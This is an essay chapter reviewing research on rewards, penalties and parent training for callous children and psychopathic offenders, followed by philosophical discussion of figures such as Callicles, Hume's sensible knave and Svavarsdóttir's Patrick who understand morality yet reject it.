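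## Treating callous children and violent boys with rewards and penalties

The colleague who borrows money from a grieving woman already knows how she feels, so explaining it to him is unlikely to change anything. Reader would start with rewards and penalties instead. Clinicians have used both for decades with callous children and violent teenagers, mainly to stop them hurting people. They have been much less concerned with whether the child ever sees why that is wrong.

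Studies of treatment with rewards and penalties can measure a child's conduct, callous-unemotional traits or motives. Conduct is what the child does, such as hitting or stealing. Researchers mostly measure the traits by having a parent answer a questionnaire. Motives are the child's reasons for behaving well when he does. Nearly all the research measures conduct, and some also measures traits.

### Learning when not to respond

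A penalty can teach only someone who connects it with what he did. Psychologists study this with passive avoidance learning, in which a person learns to hold back a response that brings punishment. In early experiments, psychopathic offenders were worse than other people at avoiding mistakes that brought an electric shock, but not mistakes that cost them money. So they seemed to care about money as much as anyone and just have little fear of pain.

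Newman and Kosson (1986), in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, had 60 prisoners play a computer game in which each man had to learn when to respond and when to hold back. Some of the men won money for correct responses and lost it for wrong ones. The others could only lose money, by making mistakes. The psychopathic prisoners responded wrongly more often than the other prisoners when there was money to win, but did just as well when they only had to avoid losing it.

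So these men could learn from penalties when they had nothing else to think about, but they had trouble when they were also pursuing a reward, as thieves nearly always are. Patients like EVR, who kept going back to the cards that paid $100, seem to have a similar problem. But the experiment only measured behavior in a game, so it doesn't show why anyone behaves well outside it.

Later results are less clear. *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information* notes that Newman and his colleagues found the difficulty mainly in psychopathic people with low anxiety. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* reports that violent offenders with antisocial personality disorder, with or without psychopathy, tended to make more of these mistakes than non-offenders, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. All the groups improved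 with practice, and whether a mistake lost them one point or 2,000 made no difference. Epstein, Poythress and Brandon, in *The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale and Passive Avoidance Learning*, found more mistakes among people with more psychopathic traits, but differences in intelligence may explain this.

Some people with no diagnosis also keep doing what gets them punished. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning*, volunteers played a game in which one of two buttons sometimes summoned a spaceship that took a fifth of their points. Most learned to avoid that button. The rest hadn't realized that pressing it summoned the spaceship. If some callous children make the same mistake, harsher penalties won't help them much. It would be better to tell the child at once, in plain words, what he did to earn the penalty.

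### Boys who stay calm in time-out

David Hawes and Mark Dadds (2005) studied boys aged four to eight whose parents had brought them to a clinic for bad behaviour. Therapists taught the parents to reward good behaviour and to use time-out for bad behaviour, which means putting the child somewhere dull for a few minutes. The parents found rewards about equally effective whether or not a boy was callous, but time-out worked less well on the callous boys. *Callous–unemotional traits as a cross-disorders construct*, which summarises treatment studies like this one, reports worse outcomes for the callous children six months after treatment.

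Those results are about conduct. Hawes and Dadds, in *Stability and malleability of callous-unemotional traits during treatment for childhood conduct problems*, also measured the traits and found that they fell in some of the boys after the training. But the study had no untreated group, so nobody can tell how many of these boys would have changed anyway.

Researchers directly tested whether therapists should give callous children more rewards and fewer time-outs, as would presumably follow if these children respond to rewards and shrug off punishment. They randomly assigned the parents of 74 children aged three to eight to learn either reward strategies or punishment strategies for five weeks, and then taught them the other kind. The results did not support the approach, because a child's callousness affected his progress no more under one method than under the other.

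Callous children may also learn from a penalty that doesn't seem to bother them. In *Affective and Behavioral Responses to Time-Out in Preschool Children With Conduct Problems*, Kimonis, Cooper and colleagues (2025) observed 87 children, about five years old on average, as their parents put them in time-out. The callous children were calmer in time-out than the others, but they didn't behave worse or stay longer. After at least three weeks of this discipline, most of the children obeyed well enough in a treatment session to avoid time-out for disobedience.

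*Fewer but Worse* (2026) compares two kinds of time-out, both starting at ten minutes, among 46 children aged 7 to 12 at a summer treatment programme. Misbehaviour doubled the time under the standard rules. The gentler rules let a child shorten it to five minutes by cooperating, and staff asked him supportive questions. The children were more aggressive and less cooperative under the gentler rules, perhaps because they concluded that the rules were negotiable. The more callous children also found the standard version more unpleasant, which is surprising if callous children are insensitive to punishment.

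Both studies measured conduct and visible emotion, not motives. A child may avoid time-out only because he has learned which behavior leads to it.

### Coaching parents to be warm

Fleming, Neo and colleagues (2022), in *Parent Training Adapted to the Needs of Children With Callous–Unemotional Traits*, changed more than the penalties. They randomly assigned 43 families with a callous, badly behaved child aged three to seven to standard or adapted parent training. In the standard training, a therapist watches through a one-way mirror and coaches the parent through a headset, first in playing with the child and praising him, and then in using time-out consistently. The adapted version added coaching in warmth and affection, tokens for good behaviour, and seven sessions in which parents taught the child to recognise other people's distress and rewarded him for responding kindly. These sessions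 are close to what Reader recommends, because they use rewards to get a child to notice needs.

By the end of treatment, 87 per cent of the children who finished it were behaving badly less often, by a margin greater than measurement error would explain. By the same standard, only 33 per cent had become less callous and only 10 per cent, or three children, had become more empathetic. Only one of these three had received the adapted training, even though it included extra sessions on other people's feelings. On one of the main measures of conduct, children in standard training got worse over the next three months, while those in adapted training did not. The two groups did not differ reliably in callousness.

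The children in adapted training started with much higher empathy scores, so they had less room to improve. Parents also provided all the ratings, and after months of work they may have seen the changes they hoped for. But they presumably hoped for more empathy too, and few reported it. So the gap between conduct and feeling is probably real, though empathy may also be harder to measure.

Fleming and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Dadds and colleagues (2012) with 195 children aged 6 to 16, some of them callous. Some families received ordinary parent training, and others also learned to recognise emotions. Among the callous children, the extra training improved both conduct and empathy, but the gain in empathy did not explain the gain in conduct. The children may have behaved better because their families had become easier to live with. *Pilot RCT integrating PMT and emotion coaching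 for children* reports that conduct and callous traits improved with or without emotion coaching, with few differences between the groups.

Some trials have found larger changes in callousness. *Possible Interventions for Preventing the Development of Psychopathic Traits* describes one with 66 families. The callousness scores of children in parent training fell by almost a standard deviation and were still about that much lower 20 months later. They fell more where mothers had become less harsh and more consistent. This fits Kochanska's findings about how children come to accept their mothers' rules, but the score measures traits rather than motives.

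Samantha Perlstein and colleagues (2023) combined 60 studies of treatments for children with serious behaviour problems, covering 9,405 participants with an average age of about ten. Behaviour problems fell by roughly one standard deviation in callous children and by about as much in the rest. The callous children started with more problems, however, and still had more at the end. Treatment had no clear overall effect on callousness itself. But treatments that included parent training reduced it by 0.21 standard deviations, so the average treated child was less callous than about 58 per cent of untreated children.

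The better-designed studies found a slightly larger effect, so poor methods probably don't explain all of it. Perlstein said in an interview for the Association for Child and Adolescent Mental Health that few studies had compared treated children with a control group, but she was optimistic because existing treatments do help these children.

Callous teenagers may also benefit from treatment. In *Callous-Unemotional Traits Do Not Predict Functional Family Therapy Outcomes for Adolescents*, Thøgersen, Bjørnebekk and colleagues (2021) followed 407 adolescents in family therapy for their behaviour and found that callousness did not predict how well the therapy went. But the study had no control group, so it can't show how much the therapy helped.

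### Two years at Penetanguishene

Some clinicians have tried to make violent men care about one another, rather than just behave better. In the 1960s, a forensic hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario, set up a therapeutic community where patients were supposed to develop empathy and responsibility by treating each other. Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey (2002) describe the programme in *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients*. Patients largely ran it and could not leave. They had to spend up to two weeks naked in a sealed room called the "total encounter capsule", where they were fed through tubes in the wall. Psychopathic patients also received LSD, alcohol and other drugs to make them less glib and aloof.

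In *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths*, Rice, Harris and Cormier (1992) compared 176 men who had spent at least two years in the programme with untreated men, most of whom had gone to prison. They matched the groups on age, offence and criminal history, and followed them for more than ten years on average. Among the psychopathic men, 77 per cent of those treated committed another violent offence, compared with 55 per cent of those untreated. Among the other men, the rates were 22 per cent for those treated and 39 per cent for those untreated.

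People often cite this as evidence that therapy makes psychopaths worse. Rice and colleagues measured only reoffending, so their results can't test the popular explanation that psychopaths learn in therapy how other people feel and use that knowledge to manipulate them. Psychopathic patients also spent more time in seclusion and in a disciplinary programme, and patients who received more of this treatment were more likely to reoffend. Skeem and colleagues knew of no analysis that had checked whether this explained the result. The matched groups may still have differed, since courts may have had reasons for sending one man to hospital and another with a similar record to prison.

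The result is also poor evidence about rewards, because they were not central to the programme. If anything, it suggests that locking callous men up together and demanding empathy from them is a bad idea.

Hare and colleagues (2000) studied men in seven English prisons. Among those who scored high on the cold and manipulative items of the psychopathy checklist, 86 per cent of the men who had taken courses in anger management and social skills were reconvicted within two years, compared with 59 per cent of those who had not. This result is sometimes taken to support the manipulation theory, but the pattern was similar for educational and vocational courses. Learning a trade seems unlikely to teach a man to exploit people, so perhaps the men who took courses already differed from those who did not.

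Good behaviour during treatment can also be misleading, because a man can do what his therapist wants without changing his mind about anything. Michael Seto and Howard Barbaree (1999) studied 283 imprisoned sex offenders in a programme to prevent reoffending. Those who scored high for psychopathy and behaved well in treatment were more than five times as likely as the rest to commit another serious offence. The pattern did not hold up when Barbaree later extended the follow-up, so we can't conclude that cooperative psychopaths are the most dangerous.

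Skeem and colleagues followed 871 psychiatric patients living in the community, 72 of whom met the criteria for psychopathy. The psychopathic patients seemed as likely as the others to become less violent if they had enough treatment. The researchers did not assign treatment at random, though they tried to adjust for some patients being more likely than others to get it. They measured violence but did not examine patients' reasons for refraining from it.

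### Points and privileges at Mendota

The Mendota Juvenile Treatment Center, in Madison, Wisconsin, takes boys that the state's ordinary juvenile institutions have struggled to manage. According to *Cognitive Training for Very High Risk Incarcerated Adolescent Males*, about half have killed someone or put a victim in hospital, and half were involved in crime before they were ten. Nearly all have been diagnosed with conduct disorder.

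In an ordinary institution, such a boy may swear at a guard, lose his privileges, and then have little reason not to hit the guard next time. Staff at Mendota try to break this cycle. They rate each boy's behaviour several times a day, and good ratings earn him privileges the next day, so he never has to wait long for a reward or a chance to make up for a bad afternoon. They also keep talking to boys who have behaved badly. They want to stop a boy's defiance from cutting him off from everyone who might help him.

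*Treatment Response of Adolescent Offenders With Psychopathy Features* (Caldwell, Skeem and colleagues, 2006) compared 56 boys who received this treatment with 85 who received the usual treatment in other institutions. All scored high on the youth version of the psychopathy checklist. Over the two years after release, the boys from the other institutions were more than twice as likely to commit a violent offence.

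This is the most encouraging result in the research on offenders, but Caldwell and colleagues did not assign the boys at random. The comparison boys had also been at Mendota, for assessment or a short stay, before returning to ordinary institutions. Staff may have kept the boys they thought they could help, or some boys may have been more willing to stay. The researchers adjusted for the differences they knew about, but there may have been others that the files didn't record. Caldwell also worked at Mendota, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

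Heather Gretton and colleagues (2000) followed adolescent sex offenders and found that, among those with high psychopathy scores, 30 per cent of the boys who completed treatment later committed a violent offence, compared with 80 per cent of those who did not. Treatment may have helped, but a boy who can finish a long programme is probably also better at staying out of trouble. Caldwell's comparison is less vulnerable to this selection problem, since the other boys had not simply dropped out, but it doesn't avoid it entirely.

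The Mendota researchers have also studied what happens before release. Caldwell, McCormick and colleagues (2007), in *Evidence of Treatment Progress and Therapeutic Outcomes Among Adolescents with Psychopathic Features*, found that boys with more psychopathic features behaved worse before treatment but still responded to it. Caldwell, McCormick and colleagues (2012), in *Treatment-related changes in psychopathy features and behavior in adolescent offenders*, measured the traits themselves with a questionnaire that 127 boys completed about their own personalities. Even a large improvement on this questionnaire would be hard to interpret, because a boy who wants to be released has a reason to say he feels guilty when he hurts people.

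Giving up on these boys would be a mistake, whatever their scores. *Juvenile Psychopathy and Community Treatment Response in Youth Adjudicated for Sexual Offenses* notes that calling a young person psychopathic can lead to harsher sentences and less access to treatment. The label may also be wrong, because taking risks and thinking mostly about oneself are fairly normal in adolescence.

### Telling concern from good behaviour

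Suppose a boy leaves Mendota and isn't known to have attacked anyone for two years. He may have come to see other people's pain as a reason not to hurt them. Or he may have learned to control his temper, found a job he would hate to lose, stopped seeing the friends he used to fight alongside, or become better at avoiding arrest. He may have learned from Mendota's points only that patience is rewarded, which he could do without caring about anybody.

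His record shows that the improvement can outlast the points, since nobody was rating him several times a day once he was out. The parent-training trials can't show this, because parents may still be handing out praise and time-outs at the three-month follow-up, in which case a child who behaves well is still responding to incentives.

A better test would be whether the boy helps someone in need after the rewards have stopped, when he thinks nobody is watching and helping means giving something up. The help should be of a kind that his treatment never rewarded. For example, he might pass a younger boy locked out in the cold while on his way to collect a privilege that he will lose if he is late. If he stops to help, he isn't just repeating something that used to earn him points.

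The treated boy might still stop to let the younger boy in because he likes to think of himself as a good person, or would feel guilty if he walked past. So the researchers should sometimes have someone else let the younger boy in first. If the treated boy is pleased that the younger boy is indoors, even though he gets no credit, he probably cares about him, as the toddlers in Hepach's experiment seemed to care about the adult. If he is annoyed at losing his chance to help, he probably cares more about his image.

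Researchers could also ask him why he stopped, though his answer would be less useful if therapists had spent months teaching him to talk about feelings. They couldn't settle the question from his empathy score either, since some people who are bad at reading others' feelings care a great deal about treating them well.

Researchers would then need to give the same test to similar boys randomly assigned to another treatment. None of the trials described here did this. They give good reason to think that most callous children can learn to behave better, and some reason to think that a minority become less callous. But the researchers didn't find out whether any of these children had begun to help people for those people's own sake.

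## Callicles, the gangster and others who understand morality and refuse it

The boys at Mendota may never have seen why anybody else's pain should matter to them. Moral philosophers have worried more about a man who fully understands why it should and still rejects morality. He is an outsider in the fourth way, by refusal, and Reader accepts that philosophy can't rule such people out. Four figures in the literature resemble him, but they don't all refuse the same thing.

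### Callicles and the young lions

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues with Callicles, an Athenian aristocrat with political ambitions, who accuses him of confusing nature with convention. Callicles says that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it only by convention. By nature, suffering wrong is more shameful, because it is worse for you and only a slave would put up with it. He says the weak majority make the laws. They fear anyone able to take more than an equal share, so they call taking more unjust and tame the ablest children "like young lions". Callicles says that one day a strong enough man will break loose and make himself master, and that this will be natural justice. Animals already behave this way, he says, and so do states, as when Xerxes invaded Greece.

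The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* finds a valid argument in Callicles' position. He holds that nature shows what is just, and that we can observe nature among animals and between states, where human conventions have no hold. The strong take from the weak there, so he concludes that it is just for them to do so. Most modern readers will reject the first premise, since how animals behave does not establish how people ought to behave. Plato could not easily make this objection, because he appealed to nature himself. His Socrates instead says that Callicles should have looked at the orderly heavens, which seem no better a guide to justice than animals.

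Socrates does better when he asks who the strong are. The many together are stronger than any one man, and they believe in equal shares, so by Callicles' own reasoning equal shares are naturally just. Callicles replies that by strong he meant brave and clever about public affairs, not physically strong. Socrates asks what such men should have more of, and whether the best shoemaker should walk about in the biggest shoes. Callicles eventually answers that a man should let his appetites grow as large as possible and have the courage and intelligence to satisfy them. Socrates compares this to filling leaky jars day and night. Callicles replies that a man whose jars are full no longer enjoys anything and might as well be a stone.

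Callicles now agrees that pleasure and the good are the same. Socrates first objects that being well off and being badly off exclude each other, as health and disease do, whereas a thirsty man who drinks feels pleasure and pain at once. A hedonist can reply that the drinker is well off in one respect and badly off in another. Socrates' second and stronger argument is that cowards enjoy an enemy's retreat at least as much as brave men do. If pleasure makes people good, cowards are as good as the brave. Callicles despises cowards, so he gives way and says that of course some pleasures are better than others.

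The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these arguments don't refute Callicles' attack on conventional justice. But they do show how many standards he has. He admires courage for its own sake, and he asks Socrates whether he isn't ashamed to bring up disreputable sexual pleasures. He scorns the man who can't protect himself "or anyone else for whom he cares", and he warns Socrates, apparently out of friendship, that a petty accuser could have him put to death.

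"Immoralist" is an awkward name for Callicles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Callicles and Thrasymachus* points out that Greek had no exact word for "morality", and that Callicles challenges the value of justice, only one of several virtues. Knoll (2021), in *Sophistic Criticisms of the Rule of Law*, reads him as an aristocratic critic of democracy who thinks the best citizens have a natural right to rule for their own advantage.

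Callicles resembles Aristotle's intemperate man, who also thinks he is right. He knows what practitioners say about justice and takes it for a trick. Offering him rewards for behaving justly would probably confirm his suspicion that justice is a way of managing the strong.

### The gangster and his mother

In *Morality* (1972), Bernard Williams starts with a man who is indifferent to moral considerations and asks what else he would have to give up. He can fight people who treat him as he treats them, but he can't complain that they have wronged him or claim a right to do as he likes. He also has to be careful about thinking himself finer and braver than the timid majority, as Callicles would, because that is already a kind of moral ideal.

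Williams thinks the man would be a psychopath if he cared about nobody, so Williams gives him some affections and makes him a gangster from the films, ruthless in business but devoted to his mother. The gangster doesn't care about fairness and helps people only when he feels like it. But when his mother falls ill, he thinks that she needs a doctor, and he fetches one. Reader's practitioner has the same thought about the toddler in the pond. Williams concludes that the gangster could enter morality without a new kind of thought. He would only have to extend one he already has to people he doesn't love, and imagining their situation more fully might be enough.

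Pantazatos (2007), in *Motivation, Moral Judgement, and the Justification of Morality*, objects that widening a man's sympathies gives him some moral motivation, but the amount is arbitrary. The gangster may let a frightened shopkeeper off on Monday and break his arm on Tuesday, when he is in a worse mood. The objection is serious if sympathy is the only source of moral motivation. Reader would agree with it, since she thinks practitioners respond to needs even on days when they don't feel like it.

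Another difficulty is that love for a few people can compete with concern for everyone else. The gangster might kill a witness to spare his mother the shame of a trial. His devotion to her is real, and if it were stronger, he would be more likely to kill the witness.

Still, Williams seems right that the gangster isn't wholly outside ethical practice. The gangster treats one person's needs as reasons in their own right, so he knows what it is to do this, even though he doesn't do it for shopkeepers. Rewards could keep him polite to them, but he has less to learn than somebody who has never helped anyone for that person's sake.

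### The knave who waits for an exception

David Hume's sensible knave is much better behaved. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume describes a man who accepts that honesty is usually the best policy, but thinks the wisest person keeps the rule and takes advantage of the exceptions. The knave doesn't want to overthrow the rule, because he would gain nothing by cheating if other people weren't honest.

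Hume offers two replies. The first is that knaves tend to overreach. They plan to cheat moderately and secretly, but then a large temptation comes along, they get caught, and nobody trusts them again. The second is that even a knave who never gets caught has given up peace of mind and satisfaction with his own conduct for "worthless toys and gewgaws". Hume admits that neither reply will convince a man whose heart doesn't rebel at the thought of cheating. Reader calls the satisfactions Hume mentions the goods of conscience, and the knave can't miss them because he has never enjoyed them. Hume's replies therefore explain why honest people needn't envy the knave without giving the knave a reason to change.

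In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to give the knave a reason to be honest. People choose their partners partly by character, and they can often tell who would cheat them if he could. Someone who is really disposed to keep fair agreements therefore gets offers that a knave doesn't, so a clever knave would do better to become honest. This is probably the best reply in the knave's own terms, but it depends on how easily people see through each other, since a very good actor could get the same offers and still cheat when it benefited him.

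Pantazatos argues that self-interest leads to moral motivation only by accident. Gauthier's reply partly avoids this objection, because it recommends being honest and not just looking honest. If the knave took the advice and it worked, he would have become honest for a selfish reason, but he would no longer check each bargain for a chance to cheat. MacIntyre hopes for a similar change in a child who at first plays chess only for candy. But the knave can't make himself mind cheating by deciding to, and until he does mind, he will still be looking for a chance to cheat, like the child who would cheat at chess if the adult left to answer the door.

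### Scientists and pear thieves

The wicked people on Reader's list either put another practice, such as research, above ethics or seek harm for its own sake.

Putting research first for an afternoon doesn't make a scientist wicked, but the Tuskegee syphilis study was much graver. From 1932 to 1972, doctors from the US Public Health Service watched the disease progress in about 400 black men in Alabama. They deceived the men about their condition and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard treatment.

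Perhaps some of these doctors knew exactly what the men needed but wanted the data more. Others may have told themselves that the results would help future patients, which is a bad moral argument rather than a refusal to listen to one. Racism may have kept others from seeing that the men's needs mattered. Only the first group fits Reader's description.

One could tell such a doctor that syphilis research is worth doing mainly because people with syphilis need a cure, so he is relying on the reason he ignores. This is a good reply to a medical researcher, but it doesn't work on someone who studies a thing purely from curiosity and never claimed that anybody needed the answer.

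Philosophers since Socrates have doubted that anyone wants harm purely for its own sake. A torturer may want to feel powerful, and an avenger usually thinks his victim deserves it. Augustine describes an apparent exception in his *Confessions*. At sixteen, he and some friends stole a load of pears they didn't want and threw most of them to the pigs. He says he loved the wrongdoing itself. But he also says he would never have done it alone, so he wanted, at least in part, to laugh about it with his friends.

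Even if someone did seek harm for its own sake, he wouldn't be indifferent to other people's pain. He would have to notice it accurately and would treat it as a reason to act, but to cause pain rather than prevent it. Reader's two steps would do little for him. Penalties may restrain him, but nobody needs to draw his attention to the cat's suffering.

### Believing that an act is wrong

These figures also differ in whether they think they are doing wrong. In *Immorality* (1984), Ronald Milo uses this difference to distinguish kinds of bad conduct that people tend to confuse. A preferentially wicked man believes his act is wrong, but prefers his own ends to avoiding wrongdoing. A perversely wicked man doesn't believe his act is wrong, because he has bad principles. A morally indifferent man believes his act is wrong and doesn't care. An amoral man has no moral beliefs about the matter.

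Callicles is perversely wicked. The gangster is probably amoral about shopkeepers, if he never considers whether extortion is wrong. Hume doesn't tell us whether his knave thinks cheating is wrong. If he does, he may be either preferentially wicked or indifferent, and we could tell which by offering him an honest way to make the same money. The preferentially wicked man would take it, because he minds cheating but minds being poor more, while the indifferent man would take whichever way was less trouble.

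Augustine's theft doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. He believed it was wrong, and by his own account the wrongness was part of the attraction.

The preferentially wicked man is hardly an outsider, because he gives moral considerations some weight, though not enough. He might behave well if he had to give up less to do so. The indifferent man gives moral considerations no weight, although he agrees that his act is wrong, and internalists say such a person can't exist.

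### Patrick can't be bothered

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir (1999) invented a man called Patrick to test whether someone can understand morality and refuse it. Virginia has risked her social position to help a stranger whom the authorities are persecuting. She meets Patrick, who could help at no apparent risk, and appeals to his compassion. He says he has no inclination to concern himself with strangers. She tells him that he has a moral obligation to help. He agrees, but still can't be bothered. When she points out how little he would have to give up, he says that isn't the issue, and he shows no regret afterwards.

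Patrick might be lying, or depressed, or confused about what "obligation" means. He might also mean what he says. Svavarsdóttir thinks we would normally choose between these explanations by finding out more about him. An internalist rules out the last one without finding out more, so the internalist has to justify doing so.

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), replies that people like Patrick try to make moral judgments and fail. He is developing an older idea that such a person calls things "right" only in inverted commas, meaning what other people call right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this idea to R. M. Hare. Smith compares such a person to a woman blind from birth who has a machine that lets her identify colours by feeling on her skin. Even if she applies colour words perfectly, some philosophers would deny that she has fully mastered them.

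That shows only that using a word reliably may not be enough to understand it. Patrick needn't be repeating anyone. Suppose nearly everybody in his country thinks the persecution is justified, and he tells Virginia that they are all mistaken. He can't be using "wrong" to report what they call wrong. He could be borrowing Virginia's standards, but if he also corrects her about a case she has misjudged, it is hard to attribute the standards to anyone but him.

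Smith also argues that Patrick could exist but would be irrational. On his analysis, judging an act right means judging that we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational. Patrick would then believe that a fully rational version of himself would want him to help, yet have no desire to help, so he would be irrational by his own standards. This is a good argument if Patrick accepts the analysis, but he might say that helping is plainly his duty and that a fully rational Patrick would stay at home. Smith then has to answer that Patrick has misunderstood the word "duty", or that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things, and nobody has shown that they would.

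Internalists can also point to how closely motives usually follow judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who protests outside an abortion clinic. If a friend convinces her that abortion is permissible, we expect her to stop. Smith thinks externalists can explain this only by attributing to good people a general desire to do whatever is right. He calls such a desire a fetish, because good people care directly about their friends, or about justice. Svavarsdóttir answers that a desire to be moral can lead someone to start helping others, and that the concern to help may later continue without that desire. If so, an outsider might come to care about people through wanting to be good, as MacIntyre's child might come to love chess after first playing for candy.

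Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, thinks each side is right about a different state of mind. In a well-known optical illusion, two lines still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. Similarly, an act can strike someone as wrong whatever he believes about it. Kauppinen holds that these moral intuitions consist of emotions and always bring some motivation, while moral beliefs may bring none. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but can't, because it doesn't feel right. Patrick would be the opposite case, since he believes he ought to help but his refusal doesn't strike him as wrong.

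This explains why both sides find their examples so convincing. It also suggests that Virginia might have tried showing Patrick something like a prisoner's letter. Kauppinen quotes survivors' descriptions of Hiroshima to show how an abstract belief about bombing civilians can turn into something a reader feels. Patrick might likewise respond to the letter even though he shrugged at the word "injustice". If he shrugged at the letter too, we would have better reason to believe him when he says he doesn't care.

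### One Patrick or a nation of them

Some internalists now accept that Patrick is possible, but only in a community where most people are motivated by their moral beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jon Tresan considers the view that a belief counts as moral only if beliefs with that content motivate people in the believer's community. If everybody in a country called cruelty "wrong" but nobody had ever been at all reluctant to be cruel, a visitor would start to doubt the translation and might suspect that the word meant something like "contrary to the old books".

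The view seems to imply that if Patrick's neighbours all lost their moral feelings overnight, Patrick, who never had any, would wake up with a different belief about persecution, which is odd. But a defender can reply that he keeps the meaning of "wrong" that he learned while the word still moved people. This fits the idea of ethics as a practice, which needs most of its members to take its reasons seriously but can survive a few who know all the rules and don't care.

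Internalists often claim to be describing what everyone means by a moral judgment, so some researchers have tested this on ordinary people. Shaun Nichols (2002) told students about John, a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Most said that John really understood that it was wrong. Caj Strandberg and Fredrik Björklund (2013) tested several versions of internalism on laypeople and found little support for the best-known ones.

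Gunnar Björnsson and colleagues (2015) question what Nichols's result shows. The students may have meant only that John knows what other people count as wrong, which is Hare's inverted-commas sense again. Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri (2017) suggest that the dispute rests partly on an ambiguity in "believe", which people use both for storing information and for something that also involves feeling or commitment. Patrick might believe in the first sense but not the second.

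The surveys can't settle whether Patrick is possible, since most people could be wrong. But they make it hard to maintain that anyone who understands moral language can see that he is impossible. He seems possible to me too, though whether he is fully rational depends on what rationality requires, which philosophers dispute.

### Giving up the word "wrong"

Patrick still makes moral judgments but has no concern for people. Ronald de Sousa recommends nearly the reverse in *Why It's OK to Be Amoral* (2024), where he argues that we would do better to drop moral concepts altogether and act on what we want and care about.

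He has four complaints about morality. Its reasons are supposed to defeat all others, it is supposed to have authority over every part of life, it encourages ugly feelings such as guilt and contempt, and it leads people to count the same reason twice. For example, if twisting your arm would hurt you, I have a reason not to do it. A moralist adds that it would be wrong, but it is wrong because it hurts, so the moralist has only repeated the first reason in grander terms.

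The charge of double counting is fair against someone who adds an act's wrongness to the reasons against it. But "wrong" can sum up those reasons without adding any weight. Most philosophers also no longer think that moral reasons always override others, which makes it less alarming that moral reasons apply so widely. A man choosing a shirt may not want to hear about the workers who sewed it, but they would exist without morality. Guilt isn't confined to morality, since people also feel it about missed piano practice, and a painful feeling may be useful when someone else has suffered from the mistake.

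De Sousa has a harder time saying what should happen when someone stops caring. A juror who is bored by the trial and dislikes the defendant still has a reason to listen if he thinks he owes the man a fair hearing. De Sousa could say that the juror cares about fairness, and very likely he does, but fairness looks a good deal like a moral consideration. The juror can also ask whether he ought to care more than he does, and it is difficult to see how de Sousa would have him phrase that question.

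De Sousa doesn't want to hurt people or treat them unfairly, and he says this is because he cares about them. On Reader's account, that puts him inside ethical practice, whatever he calls himself. Someone who pulls the toddler out of the pond because it is drowning has responded to its need, even if he doesn't think that leaving it there would be wrong. The toddler would be much safer with de Sousa than with Patrick. But de Sousa does reject the authority of shared standards over what he happens to want, which practitioners normally accept, and in this he is a little like a chess player who makes excellent moves but denies that he has to follow the rules.

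### Dog-fighting and other evil practices

Someone who refuses ethics may do so with others. If people can pursue harm together, with their own teachers and standards, there could be an evil practice, and a person could be as fully inside it as a doctor is inside medicine.

In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre doubts that torture is a practice in his sense, though he allows that some practices may be evil. Reader complains that he gives no argument for the doubt, but her own arguments don't establish much. She says that an activity aimed at harm for harm's sake couldn't be an ethical practice, because ethics is about preventing harm. That is true, but cookery is a practice without being an ethical one. She also mentions Wallace's idea that a community can criticise a practice by the requirements of its other important practices, as he does with slavery. This gives people grounds for abolishing slavery,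 but it doesn't show that slaveholding was never a practice.

Dog-fighting is a good test, and the example is Reader's own. She counts having talked a father out of teaching his son to enjoy it among the goods of conscience. Dog-fighting has breeders, trainers and referees. Enthusiasts judge a dog by standards that a newcomer can't apply, and they presumably enjoy things about a fight that he can't see. They even need some virtues, because a handler who cheats spoils the contest for the others. Socrates makes a similar point in the *Republic*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a gang of thieves can work together only if its members are just to one another.

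Harm to the dogs is not enough to disqualify dog-fighting as a practice. A defender of MacIntyre might object that the goods of a practice benefit everyone who takes part, while the dogs get only wounds. But the dogs are what Reader calls patients, the things acted on, and patients often do badly in activities that she or MacIntyre would count as practices. She has no doubt that science is a practice, and she describes scientists who dissect and experiment on what they study. If harming the patient disqualified an activity, much of science would be disqualified too.

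Dog-fighters would probably also deny that they want harm for its own sake. They would say they admire the dogs' courage, and that the dogs can't show it without getting hurt. Perhaps every lasting group of cruel people needs something like this to admire, in which case a practice devoted purely to harm may never have existed. But a practice can do terrible harm for the sake of its own internal goods. Reader can still condemn such a practice, because the dogs' needs don't depend on what their owners think.

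This is worrying for anyone who relies on MacIntyre's story about the chess-playing child. A boy might go to his first dog-fight because his father promised him sweets, and go to his tenth because he has begun to see what the men see in it. He would have learned to appreciate dog-fighting just as the child learns to appreciate chess, and he could not have told from the process that this was the wrong thing to learn.

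## What reasons, blame and conversion can do for someone who does not care

The boy who first goes to a dog-fight for sweets does not get his love of dog-fighting from the sweets. They get him through the gate, and the men and the dogs do the rest. Rewards and penalties seem to have the same limit when the aim is to make someone care about other people, and a short argument explains why:

1. Incentives work only on motives that a person already has.
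2. Caring about other people's needs for their own sake is not one of an outsider's motives.
3. So the most that incentives can do is put him where such care may arise.

### Two premises and a gap

The first premise looks safe. A reward has to be something the person wants, so Itard had to give up on sweets and try chestnuts with Victor. But the premise is only about how an incentive gets someone to act, and acting can have further effects on him. In the vegetable experiment, children tasted a vegetable because they wanted stickers, and they also came to like the vegetable.

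The second premise is true of a complete outsider by definition, but few people are complete outsiders. Whether it holds also depends on what we count as a motive. Suppose a girl has never helped anyone, but would begin to care if she saw how relieved somebody was. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, distinguishes a narrow list of a person's motives, limited to desires and similar states, from a broad one that also includes mere dispositions to become motivated. On the broad list, the girl already has the motive, so the premise is false of her. On the narrow list she lacks it, but the conclusion is then not very discouraging, because she will probably begin to care once she sees someone's relief.

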